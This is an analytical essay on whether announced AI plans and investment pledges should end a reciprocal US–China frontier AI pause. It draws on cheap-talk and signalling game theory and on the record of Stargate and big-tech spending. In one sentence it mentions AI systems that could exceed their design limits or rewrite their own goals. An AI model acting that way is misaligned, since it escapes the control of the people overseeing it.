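# Should announced AI plans and investment pledges end a reciprocal pause?

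## What is a reciprocal AI pause, and what counts as an announcement?

In a reciprocal artificial intelligence (AI) pause, each rival halts frontier AI development only as long as the other does. Frontier development is work on models more capable than any that exist today. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do nearly all of it. People who propose a pause fear that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than their makers are learning to understand and control them. They want the pause to be reciprocal because a party that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival that continues.

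In a reciprocal AI pause between two states, A and B, each promises that, as long as the other does the same, no developer on its territory will train a model with more than a set amount of computation or do research meant to make such models stronger. This forbidden work is called covered training. Everything else stays legal, including selling access to existing models, adopting them in hospitals, and studying how they work. The pledge also names a trigger, the conduct or evidence that frees the other party to resume. In the simplest version, the trigger is a covered training run. If inspectors catch B's largest laboratory conducting one, A may restart its own covered training, which is called resumption.

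Now suppose the inspectors have found no such run. B's government publishes a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2035. A month later, a group of investors in B pledges 300 billion dollars for data centres, and B's largest laboratory publishes a roadmap that includes a much stronger model. These are announcements, meaning public statements of future AI activity. Nobody in B has yet done anything the pause forbids. A's own laboratories, which have been losing money since the pause began, want to resume at once. Would A be right to let them?

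A reciprocal pause ends because of what one party believes about its rival's conduct, and an announcement can change that belief long before the conduct itself changes. By contrast, a company that delays a model to do safety work ends the delay when it thinks the work is good enough.

### From words to a finished model

Several steps lie between an announced plan and a new frontier model, and at most of them somebody still has the power to refuse.

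1. Statement. An official or an executive tells the public what is going to happen.
2. Budget. A parliament appropriates the money, or a company's board and its lenders commit it.
3. Contract. The developer orders chips, signs for electricity and secures a site. From here on, backing out costs money.
4. Building. Crews put up the data centre, install the chips and connect the power.
5. Training run. Engineers start the computation. It begins with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities.
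6. Finished model. After further training and tests, the developer has a system that it can sell or put to work on its own research.

An announcement is only the first step, even when it is about the fifth or sixth. Under the pledge between A and B, a party is in breach only once it begins covered work, which for a large model means the training run. Announced projects have a mixed record of getting that far.

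Not every project goes through every step on this list. A laboratory that already owns enough chips can go from statement to training run without a new budget, contract or building, so the same announcement may come ten years before a finished model or only a few months, depending on what the announcer already has. Research is even harder to place on the list because a small team can begin it on existing machines without any of the middle steps.

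### Who makes the promise

A government plan usually comes from a head of government or a ministry. Whoever announces it has authority over permits, public land and export licences but often controls only part of the money. In the United States, for example, Congress must appropriate public funds, and private companies pay for most frontier training. The aims tend to be broad. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites President Trump's pursuit of "dominance" in AI and President Xi's ambition for global leadership. Neither aim is tied to a model, a date or an amount of computation, and a state could pursue either one through chips, exports or wide adoption without starting a covered run.

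Investment pledges come from company heads and investors, sometimes alongside a politician. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in US data centres over four years. Such a pledge is specific about the sum and often the site, but less specific about where the money will come from, because the total can include loans and partners not yet secured. It also may not specify what the finished computers will be used for.

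Laboratory roadmaps come from the people who control the chips and staff, so they can act soonest and give the most exact details. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he put GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and a recent model at about 0.76, and wrote that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki published the numbers to argue for shared limits, but a rival in a reciprocal pause could just as easily read that last range as OpenAI's target.

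### Plans that a pause would allow

Some announcements describe conduct that almost any serious pause would forbid, such as "We will begin pretraining our next frontier model in January." Others describe conduct that a pause may well permit, such as building data centres to serve existing models to customers, or running programmes to spread the use of AI. China's AI Plus initiative of 2025, for example, promotes AI across industry and public services.

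A state that intends to keep the pause has good reason to announce plans that the pause permits. Semafor argues that even if frontier development stopped today, current models could feed years of innovation and growth, but the full benefits would require more data-centre capacity. A government that had just given up better models would presumably want to get more out of the ones it has. So a surge of spending on AI infrastructure is roughly what one should expect from a party that complies, as well as from one preparing to cheat.

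Many of the chips that run AI models can also train them, so a 300-billion-dollar project cannot be classed as either forbidden or permitted if its backers do not state its purpose. Even if they do state one, they can change it after construction.

It is also unclear which research a pause would cover. Anthropic, the US laboratory that makes the Claude models, said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. It exempted safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. Under a reciprocal pause, a foreign government would have to make the same judgement from outside the company, perhaps based only on a press release.

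### Where things stood in early December 2026

No reciprocal AI pause existed. The closest things were voluntary delays by individual companies and proposals that their rivals had not yet accepted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did much to set the terms of the debate in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI had begun to help build its successors and that companies should add capabilities more slowly. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to how to verify compliance.

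On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on law but not on a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. A reciprocal pause would address only the first reason, since China would not pull ahead if it paused too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumed that he would not.

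Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described the decision as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems a fair description of the commercial cost, but the delay is narrow as a pause. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and that the company will extend the delay if its security work falls short by January.

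This arrangement does not depend on what OpenAI, Google or a Chinese laboratory does. Outsiders also cannot check it, as the Tech Trenches critic complained, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The critic also recalled an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did too, and dismissed it as one the company would never have to keep. If that description is right, the earlier pledge was closer in form to a reciprocal pause than anything Anthropic offered in November.

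OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, comes closer to describing the problem that a reciprocal pause would have to solve. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, recall that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". They complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. They propose evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human beings, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before developers pass each threshold.

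The idea builds on Pachocki's post of 22 November, which proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Progress in safety research would lift such a limit, regardless of what rivals did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

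Governments were further from a pause than the companies were. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. Taken at face value, this is an objection to pausing alone, which would no longer apply if China agreed to pause. The Center for American Progress considers that reading possible, but also a more pessimistic one, in which the US position would stay the same even if China cooperated.

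Comments by senior Chinese figures gave Bessent some support. The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that at a Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, answered the American calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. Neither man was announcing government policy, and both saw room for cooperation on safety.

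After the Trump–Xi summit in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments and a line for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November and that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. Experts told VOA they expected at most a mechanism for reporting incidents, not a comprehensive agreement on AI. Even that is in doubt, because Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to The Free Press Journal.

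Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out conditions that included distinguishing a genuine security threat from mere technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress. An announced national AI plan could be either, and the two governments have no agreed way to tell which.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a mutual pause comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Semafor describes a pause in frontier research lasting a couple of years, with elaborate checks to stop China and other countries from cheating, and compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders set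 aside politics and greed. Under Plan A, computing capacity keeps growing while the two governments hold back progress in algorithms. A party to such an agreement could therefore announce an enormous data centre without breaching it, but would breach it by running even a small secret research team.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose A resumes covered training because of B's $300 billion investment pledge. Half the investors then withdraw, and the data centres that do open serve customers with old models. A's decision was a false alarm, meaning that it resumed over an announced plan that would not have led to covered training. B sees A's laboratories at work, which sets off B's own trigger, and B resumes too. Both states are now doing covered training, which neither was doing a month earlier.

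Alternatively, A treats the pledge as talk and stays paused. The rival puts up the buildings and starts a covered training run in one of them, which A's inspectors do not find until the model is nearly finished. This is a missed advance, meaning that A stayed paused while its rival trained a model, until it was too late to respond. The announcement was accurate, and A had known about it for two years. A government could seldom miss an advance if it resumed at every bold speech, but the pause would soon end. Waiting for a finished model avoids false alarms, though the government may be the last to find out.

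## When does an announcement reveal what a rival will do?

An announcement is evidence of a party's plans only to the extent that a party with other plans would have announced something different. Suppose B announces a 300-billion-dollar project. If B would have announced the same project in the same words while meaning to keep the pause, A's analysts can't learn from the pledge whether B will train.

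Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked when it is sent. A ministry's ten-year AI plan comes close to this. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be informative, because the listener acts on them and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistakes has a reason to be truthful. In their example, a worker tells an employer whether she is suited to a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the employer cannot monitor her work, she says she is suited to it whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing.

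Rivals in a pause share only some interests. Each would suffer if the other resumed because of a misunderstanding, but each would also like the other to worry a little less than it should.

### How much a biased speaker can reveal

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn in this middle ground. A sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, the receiver chooses an action, and the two want somewhat different actions. The size of that difference is the bias, b.

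Say B knows what share s of its new computing complex is suited to covered training, from 0 to 1, while A knows only that every share is equally likely. After hearing B's statement, A chooses how closely to inspect the complex, a, on the same scale. A wants inspection to match the share exactly. B finds inspectors a nuisance and wants b less than that, though not far less, because a barely inspected site would feed the suspicions that end pauses. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between A's choice and the one it wanted:

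A's loss = (a − s)²

B's loss = (a − (s − b))²

B can sometimes credibly tell A roughly what the number is, but not exactly. If A believed an exact number, B would understate it by b. A would expect this and add b back, so B would understate by more, until A could learn nothing from the number B gave. Farrell and Rabin point out that this reasoning assumes B's statements must be precise. If B has only a few broad statements to choose from, the next milder one may understate the truth by more than B wants, so B may prefer the accurate one.

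So in equilibrium B divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one the truth lies in, and A inspects at the midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, B must be indifferent between the two statements. That requires each interval to be 4b wider than the one above it, and N intervals fit on the scale only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so B has at most three distinguishable messages. These are "less than 53 per cent", "53 to 87 per cent" and "more than 87 per cent", and A responds with inspection levels of 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. If the true share is 0.90, B would like A to choose 0.85. A chooses 0.93 if B truthfully says "more than 87 per cent" and 0.70 if B says "53 to 87 per cent". Since 0.93 is closer to 0.85, B tells the truth. With b = 0.25 or more, B cannot send even two distinguishable messages, so A does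 best to ignore whatever B says and choose 0.5.

The reassuring message, "mostly for customers", is the vaguest of the three because it covers more than half the scale. An admission that nearly everything could be used for training is fairly exact. The calculation also suggests that official statements are least useful when A most wants them. A rival that plans to train in secret wants far less inspection than A does, so b is large and the rival's statements give A no information.

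Even with a small bias, the two sides may not communicate this well. There is always another equilibrium in which A ignores every statement, so B has no reason to say one thing rather than another. Farrell and Rabin think this prediction is absurd for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Promises that pay whatever the speaker intends

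Asked of a promise to cooperate, that question often has a discouraging answer. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed this in 1990 with two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope. Each chooses, without seeing the other, between a stag, which takes two to catch, and rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
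| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says she will hunt stag. Her statement is self-committing because, if she expects Calliope to believe it, she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because she wants Calliope to believe it even when it is false. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when they both hunt rabbits. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the promise. Calliope also needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that Artemis will hunt stag before doing so herself is worth the risk.

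Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that in practice talking would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They are more pessimistic about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In that game, a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

In their closest example to a reciprocal pause, one of two competing companies proposes that both cut output to raise prices, and that each return to full production if the other cheats. If the companies care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But a company that intends to cheat would make the same proposal, because it profits while its rival holds back. The proposal is self-signalling only if retaliation leaves the cheating company sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. B's statement that "We will stay paused as long as you do" is therefore weak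 evidence of its intentions unless B expects to be worse off after breaking the pause than if there had been no pause.

An announced build-up is harder to explain, because B seems to gain nothing by alarming A. If A were the only listener, it could conclude that the threat was real, since a party that intended to comply would not invite retaliation. But A is rarely the only listener, and B is often addressing someone else.

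### Talking to investors while the rival listens

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows which of two things is true and addresses two audiences, each of which then acts. The speaker's total gain is the sum of what it gets from each audience. An audience can believe a public statement if, whichever thing is true, the speaker gains at least as much overall from honesty as from lying.

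Suppose B's largest laboratory knows whether it will use the new complex for covered training or only to serve existing models. Investors will pay more if they expect covered training, but A will resume its own training if it expects the same. The figures below are invented, and each is what the laboratory gains by telling the truth about its plan rather than lying.

| Who hears it | Laboratory will train | Laboratory will only serve |
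|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | +6 | −3 |
| A alone | −5 | +5 |
| Both, in public | +1 | +2 |

A laboratory that will only serve old models would tell investors in private that it is going to train, and a laboratory that will train would tell A in private that it is not. Neither audience can therefore trust a private claim. When the claim is public, a lie that helps the laboratory with one audience hurts it with the other, so the laboratory does better by telling the truth whether or not it plans to train. Farrell and Gibbons call this case mutual discipline.

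Suppose investors pay so much for a frontier training plan that the serving laboratory loses 8 instead of 3 by telling them the truth. Its gain from being honest in public falls from +2 to −3, so it also announces frontier training. A then hears the same announcement from both kinds of laboratory and cannot tell which one it faces.

A therefore has to judge, in part, whether the laboratory would lose more than it gained by misleading its own investors. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a company whose public claims reach both the capital market and a potential competitor. If the company would be honest when speaking to the capital market alone, and cares more about that market than about the competitor, the competitor can learn something from its public claims. If it cares more about keeping the competitor out, the capital market can't trust those claims either. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini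 and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the original listener.

A speaker sometimes does best by being vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay with the firm unless she learns that the other is getting it. A boss who wants to keep both says nothing. B's laboratory would be in the same position if investors kept paying until somebody ruled out using its computers for training, and A stayed paused until somebody confirmed that use. The laboratory would then benefit from leaving the computers' purpose unstated, whatever it planned.

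A head of government may announce a plan to lead the world in AI because voters would punish apparent weakness. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011), a survey of the pair's own work on conflict, describes a leader who loses office if he holds back while a rival acts aggressively, and who therefore acts more aggressively than a dictator would. That part of the analysis doesn't include speeches, but such a leader would presumably want to sound tough too. Local officials control permits and often tax relief, and they mostly want jobs and construction, so a developer talks to them about acreage and opening dates. A learns about buildings from such talk. A boast may also come from somebody with no authority over training, including an outsider who would like the pause to collapse.

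Private diplomacy avoids some of this. Farrell and Gibbons remark that negotiating a treaty entirely in public might leave only "vacuous posturing". But B would give a private assurance even if it meant to train, which is the problem Aumann identified.

### The American safe harbour

For companies listed in the United States, the law further reduces the legal risk of making optimistic projections. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, including projected capital spending and plans for future products, which make up most of an AI announcement. Shareholders who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

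The legal protection for forecasts does not cover statements of present fact or a company's initial public offering, and it applies only to private lawsuits, so regulators can still act. A listed company therefore risks almost nothing by saying "We expect to invest 300 billion dollars over four years", but it could lose a great deal by saying "We have signed contracts for the first 50 billion" if that were untrue. A should give more weight to the claim about signed contracts, even though the sum is much smaller.

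### What it costs to back out

Spending money can make an announcement more believable. A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too expensive for a party without the stated intention. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders send one. They can sink costs by spending money at the start, for example on mobilising troops, that they won't get back whatever they do next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually because voters would punish them.

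Most steps between a speech and a data centre do a little of both:

| Act | Cost sunk at once | Extra cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | Embarrassment, if voters or investors care |
| Appropriation | Little until an agency spends the money | A new vote, and anger from those who expected the money |
| Cancellable contract | Any deposit | The cancellation fee |
| Non-refundable payment | The whole sum | None from the payment itself |

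The size of a contract can overstate the buyer's commitment. If the buyer can cancel a 10-billion-dollar chip order for a 5 per cent fee, A should treat the order as a 500-million-dollar commitment. An appropriation is stronger evidence than a speech because other politicians had to agree to it, but a legislature can usually take back unspent money.

In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, meaning that they never pay for a signal, or stake their reputation on one, and then back down when challenged. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. He showed that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. Data centres resemble mobilised troops because once B has built one, it can start a covered run sooner, whatever its reason for building it. A then has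 reason to worry about what B could do, but still does not know what B intends.

A speaker can also combine words with sunk money. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied a version of Sobel and Crawford's problem in which the speaker can publicly burn money as well as talk. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks had earlier studied how burning money can make more outcomes possible than talk alone.

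Even a non-refundable payment of 300 billion dollars for data centres, made in full, is not a costly signal that B plans covered training, because B would want more data centres even if it intended to comply. A could learn more from a much smaller payment for something that is of little use without a frontier run, perhaps the very fast links that let tens of thousands of chips work on a single model. However, B might also want some of those links for serving large models.

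### When talk keeps frightened rivals from arming

So far, talk has looked vague at best and sometimes useless. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a more hopeful result for rivals who arm mainly because they fear each other.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A state that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains μ if the other stays unarmed. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Most states would prefer that neither armed, but every state would arm if it were sure the other would. A few have costs so low (c below μ) that they arm whatever the other does.

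Without talk, those few can lead every state to arm. Suppose, for illustration, that d = 10, μ = 0.5, and each state's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. About 6 per cent of possible states arm regardless. A state with a cost slightly above 0.5 would prefer restraint, but a 6 per cent chance of losing 10 is enough to make it arm as well. Counting those states raises the share to 14 per cent, which leads the next group to arm, and the share continues to rise through 22, 33, 45, 60, 78 and 98 per cent until all arm. Yet 94 per cent would have stayed unarmed if they had been sure the other side would too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain whenever F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or less.

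Now let both states say either "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same moment before they decide. It seems that everybody should say "Dove", since everybody wants the other side unarmed. But states also want to avoid guessing wrong about each other, and those with moderately low costs care about this most. That makes the following equilibrium possible:

- States with very low costs say "Dove" and then arm, hoping to catch a trusting rival.
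- States with moderately low costs say "Hawk". If the other also says "Hawk", neither arms.
- The remaining states, which have the highest costs and are least inclined to arm, say "Dove" and stay unarmed if the other says "Dove" too.
- If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm.

Saying "Hawk" provokes more arming, but it also lets the speaker know exactly what the other state will do. It stops the spiral too, because the moderately tough states are no longer among those that say "Dove", so fear can't spread from the few real aggressors to the peaceful majority.

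With the numbers above, the chance that neither state arms rises from zero to about 41 per cent. Both arm in about 36 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 22 per cent or so, one state arms against a rival that trusted it. If μ falls to 0.05, so that fewer than 1 per cent of states would arm regardless, the chance that neither arms rises to about 70 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this chance approaches 100 per cent as μ approaches zero.

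In this equilibrium, the states that talk tough would stay unarmed if they could be sure of their rival, while the most dangerous states sound conciliatory. If A and B resembled these states, A would be wrong to take B's national AI plan as proof of the worst intentions, or to relax because B's leaders sounded friendly. But A could not ignore the plan either. A state that has said "Dove" and hears "Hawk" still arms, and is right to, because it knows the other state will arm too.

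The result depends on several assumptions. Both sides must talk as well as act, and must interpret messages in the same way. Each must know its own motives but be unsure of the other's, and one side's motives must be unrelated to the other's. The two states speak only to each other, with no investors or voters listening, and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Above all, nearly everybody must prefer mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström say that if striking first brings a large advantage, the situation is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, and their findings on talk no longer apply.

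That last assumption is the most doubtful one for AI. If B's leaders believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate the other for good, then μ is enormous and no exchange of statements will reassure A. If a few months' lead would bring only better products and some prestige, B has much less to gain from cheating. The pause itself can also lower μ, because B gains little from a head start if A's inspectors find a covered run in its first weeks and A can respond in time.

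## How often do announced AI plans become computing capacity and models?

Another way to judge B's 300-billion-dollar pledge is to look at what became of earlier ones. The yearly spending plans of the largest US technology companies have the best record, and in 2025 those companies spent well over what they had announced. Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar project launched in January 2025, has seven US sites, one of which was confirmed to be running by late 2026. For several government-backed pledges, the amount of running capacity is not known.

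The record also depends on whether signed contracts count as delivery. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity, originally set for 2029. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* that OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Three gigawatts of data centres take longer than 90 days to build, so OpenAI was evidently counting contracts. Stargate's only running site had about 0.3 gigawatts in operation that month.

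### Stargate from launch to late 2026

Work on Stargate's first site began before the project was launched at the White House. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record based on satellite images, permits and company statements, crews began clearing land in Abilene, Texas, at the end of May 2024. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the developer, applied to build a gas power plant there five months before the launch. A rival that relied on the White House ceremony to learn when the project started would have dated it almost eight months too late.

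The Abu Dhabi investor MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in the four-year pledge, and the partners promised the first 100 billion dollars "immediately". Whether they had the money was disputed from the start, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. In March 2026, sources told CNBC that OpenAI still owned no data centre outright and bought its capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Other companies therefore bear much of the financial risk. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, was reportedly carrying more than 100 billion dollars of debt to meet its Stargate commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

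Some of OpenAI's other backers reduced their promises over time. Nvidia, which makes the chips, signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that this became a $30 billion stake. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia also cut its backstop for OpenAI, a form of financial guarantee, from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

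Construction at Abilene went better than the financing. The figures below are from Epoch AI and are in megawatts of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and lighting add about 50% to that.

| Date | Running at Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 103 MW | Estimate from images and company statements |
| December 2025 | 206 MW | Estimate from a building permit and images |
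| May 2026 | 412 MW | Estimate |
| September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 824 MW | Estimate; Oracle had given no date |

The first two buildings went up faster than any other build Cleanview has measured, but the later ones fell behind. As of March 2026, the whole campus was due by the middle of the year, so it finished several months late if Epoch AI's November date is right. Cleanview also disputes the May figure and says the third and fourth buildings were still offline in June.

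Even specialists with satellite images have misjudged the site. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of total power. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* halved the estimate because Oracle had posted that only 200 megawatts of IT power was running. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in the satellite images. A's intelligence services would have the same difficulty if they had to judge B's progress from such images.

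Six other US sites were under development by then. The partners had announced five of them in September 2025, bringing planned capacity to 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than 400 billion dollars over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 the plan for all seven sites exceeded 9 gigawatts, but none of the six newer sites had any capacity running. The one in Shackelford County, Texas, has since made progress. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the site's power supplier received a permit for 620 gas engines in November, and that an earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Epoch AI expects the campus's tenth and last building to start operating in November 2028. New Mexico's land office blocked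 the pipeline that would have brought gas to a 2.2-gigawatt site there.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost 31.2 billion dollars, about 6 per cent of the announced 500 billion, with nearly half of the four years gone. This figure understates total spending because it leaves out whatever the partners have spent on the other sites. It is also a weak guide to how the project will turn out, since most of those sites are not due until late 2028. In July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that spending lagged "substantially" behind the announcement. Theirs is an advocacy paper, and they disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part. Epoch AI judged more carefully in April that the partners had begun early enough to finish by 2029, but that problems with money or equipment, or local opposition, could still stop them.

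OpenAI has already dropped some of its plans. In March 2026 it gave up an expansion that would have taken Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. Financing talks had failed, and power would not have been ready for about a year, by which time Nvidia would have been selling a better chip. Oracle called the press coverage "false and incorrect". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) notes that Oracle had also completed leasing for a separate 4.5 gigawatts. That was true of the wider deal but didn't settle whether the Abilene expansion had been cancelled. OpenAI also paused a project in Britain and abandoned one in Norway.

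The capacity that OpenAI gave up may have stayed in the United States. Microsoft took 900 megawatts next to the Abilene campus. At another Texas site, the cloud company TensorWave let a lease of up to 650 megawatts lapse. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, the developer then reached a preliminary deal with an unnamed large cloud company for 600 megawatts there, while TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts from other data centres. If A is concerned about B's total national computing power, a cancelled project should reassure it only if nobody else takes the site.

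By March 2026, Stargate's first two buildings in Abilene were training models and serving them to customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Under a pause, A would have needed to know how much computing time went to each use, which satellite images cannot show.

### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI has changed its spending projections much faster than it has built data centers. In November 2025 Altman was defending commitments of $1.4 trillion. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, as Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in* reported, citing CNBC. The cut was probably smaller than those figures suggest, because Altman had described the $1.4 trillion as covering eight years. Spread evenly, that would have been about $875 billion by the end of 2030, although OpenAI would presumably have spent less in the early years.

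OpenAI's spending projection then rose again. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* put it at around 750 billion dollars through 2030, citing a person who knew the projections. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of 856 billion dollars in a July presentation. The two figures may not cover the same costs.

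Between November and July, the total fell by more than half and recovered at most about a third of the loss, while more buildings went up at Abilene. A would have learned more from the contracts. 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had signed for 6 gigawatts with Oracle, most of it still in development, and had extended its Amazon cloud contract to eight years and 138 billion dollars. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary in August. That campus would be larger than the seven Stargate sites combined.

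### Companies that spent more than they planned

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft tell investors each year roughly how much they expect to spend on buildings and equipment, and later report what they spent. The table compares their forecasts from early 2025 with their actual spending, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | about 100 | about 130 |
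| Alphabet, 2025 | about 75 | 91 |
| Meta, 2025 | 60 to 65 | 72 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | about 80, AI data centres only | 88, all capital spending |

Three of the four clearly exceeded their forecasts. Microsoft may have too, but its two figures don't measure the same thing. After the first quarter's results, Tom's Hardware put the four companies' spending plans for 2026 at about 725 billion dollars, 77 per cent more than the 410 billion they spent in 2025. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about 220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between 195 and 205 billion. Full-year spending for 2026 will not be known until early 2027.

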